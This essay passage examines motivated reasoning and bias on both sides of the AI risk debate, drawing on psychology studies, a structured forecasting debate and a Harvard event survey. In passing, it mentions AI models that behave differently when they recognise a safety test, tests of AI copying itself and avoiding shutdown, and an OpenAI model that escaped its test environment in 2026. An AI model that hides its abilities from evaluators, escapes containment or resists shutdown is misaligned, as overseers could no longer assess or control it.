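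A belief's origins do matter when they have no connection with the truth. If a person tosses a coin to decide what to believe, her belief is unjustified. Kahane's more realistic example is a mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. He calls such influences "off track", and counts many kinds of motivated reasoning among them. A debunking argument traces a belief to such an influence. The table applies a debunking argument to two invented people.

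| Step | An investor who thinks AI is safe | A campaigner who thinks AI will be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Causal premise | He believes it because his fund owns shares in AI companies | She believes it because her friends and her employer do |
| Epistemic premise | His shares would have led him to believe it even if AI were dangerous | Her friends and employer would have led her to believe it even if AI were harmless |
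| Conclusion | His belief is unjustified | Her belief is unjustified |

We can test the epistemic premise by asking the campaigner and the investor how they would interpret evidence that has not arrived yet. Suppose a company is about to run a safety test on a new model. The campaigner says that a failure would show the model is dangerous, and that a pass would show it is clever enough to hide its abilities. She is counting either result as evidence of danger, which breaks Bayes' rule. If a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to fail, it must also be less likely to pass, so a pass should lower her estimate of the danger, though perhaps only slightly, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The investor makes the same error if he takes a clean record as proof that AI is safe and an accident as proof that it is too clumsy to do real harm.

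Even a successful debunking argument does not show that a belief is false. A listener can only discount what the investor says, just as Dana distrusted an expert because of his remedy. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking, which would leave the question unanswered.

He also sets a high standard for the causal premise, which holds only if the off-track influence explains the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth contributes to it. The campaigner may have first worried about AI because her friends did, then studied the subject and found good reasons that now sustain her belief. In that case, her friends' influence no longer explains her belief in the way the argument requires.

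Most of the motives that researchers have measured, including the modest one in Thaler's experiment, are too weak to meet this standard. A motive of that size is a good reason to give less weight to what someone says about AI, but not to ignore it.

### The bias blind spot

People who call an opponent biased often assume that they are less biased themselves. Ballantyne describes the reasoning this way: one of us has made a mistake because of bias, and I am not biased, so it must be you. The weak point in this argument is the premise that I am not biased.

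Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to judge new information by whether it fits one's views. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias on a scale from 1 to 9, giving themselves a mean of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Since Stanford students might have good reason to think they reason better than most people, Pronin and colleagues asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less biased, but the gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85.

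In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 of them (87 percent) rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves on such traits. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had overrated themselves, while the other 60 said that their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Some of the 60 may have been right, since about half of any group is better than its middle member, but they could not all have been right unless the study happened to attract unusually good students.

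These were small studies of students at one university, but the main result has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the work in preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology study.

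Ballantyne attributes the blind spot partly to the evidence people use. They judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inwards, where a biased judgment feels the same as a sound one. He compares this with a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen, which would impair her reasoning without her noticing. Rechecking her fuel calculation will not help, because she needs an instrument that measures oxygen. Similarly, people arguing about AI could write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, or ask an opponent to check their reading of a bill.

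Intelligence does not seem to protect people much from myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when judging evidence and arguments. Stanovich and two colleagues (2013) reported that the size of this bias shows very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. On one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and more intelligent people were no more balanced. Two experiments that Stanovich and Richard West published in 2007 involved over 1,400 university students, according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*.

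The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes myside bias as "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples. Students vary less in intelligence than the general public, which makes any relation harder to detect. Still, Stagnaro and colleagues found something similar for numerical skill, which neither reduced nor increased the effect of political identity. So the technical brilliance of many people on both sides of the AI debate is not evidence that they judge it fairly.

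### Motives among supporters and in the industry

Supporters of AI safety regulation may have reputations, friendships and careers to protect. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would find it embarrassing to decide that the title was wrong. Researchers at non-profit groups may depend on donors who worry about AI, and people who already dislike technology companies may welcome a reason to restrain them.

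Some supporters of regulation also have motives to think it unnecessary. Ballantyne gives the example of a father judging his own son's performance in a music contest. Their relationship is normally a good reason to doubt his verdict, but a weaker one if he is a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Many people who fear AI also enjoy technology, hope that AI will cure diseases and would be delighted to learn that it was safe. Others work for AI companies and would lose money if the rules they support became law. Listing only the motives that lead towards fear would be as unfair as saying that the father is judging his son without mentioning the father's training.

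People in the industry have more money at stake. Strict rules could reduce the value of their shares, delay their products or end their jobs. Some have also paid to influence the law. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

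However, companies with similar financial interests do not always take the same position on regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic may expect rules to hurt its rivals more. But if a financial interest can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, citing that interest does not explain why a company chose one over the other.

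Financial and identity motives predict different changes of mind. If an engineer opposes licensing because she owns AI shares, her opposition should weaken after she sells them, and she should object least to rules that cost her company nothing. If she opposes it to keep her standing among colleagues, selling the shares should make no difference, but moving to a workplace where everyone favours licensing might. A voter who works in a bakery and owns no AI shares has little financial motive to oppose a test for AI models, so only identity could plausibly distort her judgment of it.

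A financial interest can also make people say things they do not believe. A lobbyist who thinks AI is dangerous but argues against regulation for a salary is being insincere, which is different from reasoning badly. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, though, people who had to argue for a proposal became more favourable to it, so the lobbyist may eventually persuade himself. But many people whose beliefs suit their salaries will have chosen the job because they already held those beliefs.

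### Two months of argument about AI risk

If party loyalty or ignorance of the other side's arguments caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, the disagreement should shrink when well-informed people argue at length outside party politics. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged such a debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and published the results in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

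*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls in which members of opposing groups had to summarise each other's views. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
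| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of some severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The estimates hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of the six attributed this to AI starting to get attention from governments and the public, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so poor understanding does not seem to have been the obstacle.

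Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 of nearly 23 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

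More general differences in outlook lay behind these. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. People can differ in this way without wanting to reach a particular answer.

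The project could not rule out motivated reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation but did not test for it, and both groups' estimates are also consistent with everyone defending a position. One of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. That could be loyalty, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the project also provides little evidence of how the public would respond.

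A sceptic could give a low estimate of the risk and still take it seriously. One wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. Someone who holds this view may support regulation that a person with a higher estimate opposes.

The journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). By then AI had advanced faster than either side expected. In the 2022 forecasting tournament from which the project drew its sceptics, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that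 September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that occurred.

This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It doesn't settle who was right about catastrophe, since AI can be very capable without killing anyone. A bad forecast is also not evidence of a motive. A better test would be to question the same sceptics again. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 comes close to that. If their views did not change at all, they would need to explain why the escape fell short of the standard they had set.

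### An evening at Harvard

Surveys from a public event in March 2026 seem at first to show that argument works much better. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and afterwards. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

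The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The largest shift was among those who knew little about the subject. Nine of those 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The people in that room were very unlike the public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and their initial estimates averaged about 50 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16 percent. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up to check whether the change lasted. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

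Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But a person who heard a welcome conclusion would also feel more confident, so we can't use confidence to tell learning from motivated reasoning.

The Harvard result is compatible with the forecasting project's. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views, but people who already knew the arguments mostly did not. Nearly everyone in the forecasting project either knew the arguments beforehand or spent weeks studying them. Someone who barely changes her mind after hearing an argument for the tenth time may have taken it into account years ago.

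### Signs of motive in a particular case

Showing that a motive is distorting someone's judgment requires evidence about how she reasons, beyond the fact that her opinion suits her. The best evidence is a standard that changes with the party label. Suppose a critic demands proof that AI is dangerous before accepting a testing rule from a Democratic governor, but accepts a similar rule from a Republican president based on a few warnings. If she knows what both rules say and trusts both governments about equally, the difference is hard to explain without a motive. The same test applies to a supporter of regulation who calls a government power over AI companies reckless under one president and prudent under the next.

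Indifference to amendments is another sign. A critic who still warned of jail after learning that SB 1047 no longer contained the perjury provision had stopped responding to the bill. Ballantyne thinks it can be fair to infer bias when someone has conclusive evidence and still rejects what it shows. Evidence about what a bill says is often conclusive, which is rarely true of evidence about the future of AI. Supporters can ignore the text too, for example by still calling a bill modest after someone has shown them that it bans existing models.

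The third sign, a critic's silence about comparable rules from their own side, is the weakest. As with Alexander's complaint about the Trump administration's chip rules, the critic may not have heard of the other rule, or the two rules may differ. Silence is stronger evidence when the critic writes about AI policy every week and has discussed the other rule without objecting. Criticism of one's own side, like the Cato Institute's complaints about a Republican administration, counts against explaining the opposition by motive.

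Several signs together can make a strong case. Suppose one initially sees a 30 percent chance that a critic is defending her party, and each sign is twice as likely if she is. One sign raises the chance to 46 percent, two to 63 percent and three to 77 percent. But this assumes that the signs are independent, and someone who hasn't followed the news could show all three. She might not know about the amendment or her own party's rule, and might judge each proposal by the little she has heard about it. The easiest way to find out is to send her the amended text and ask whether she still objects.
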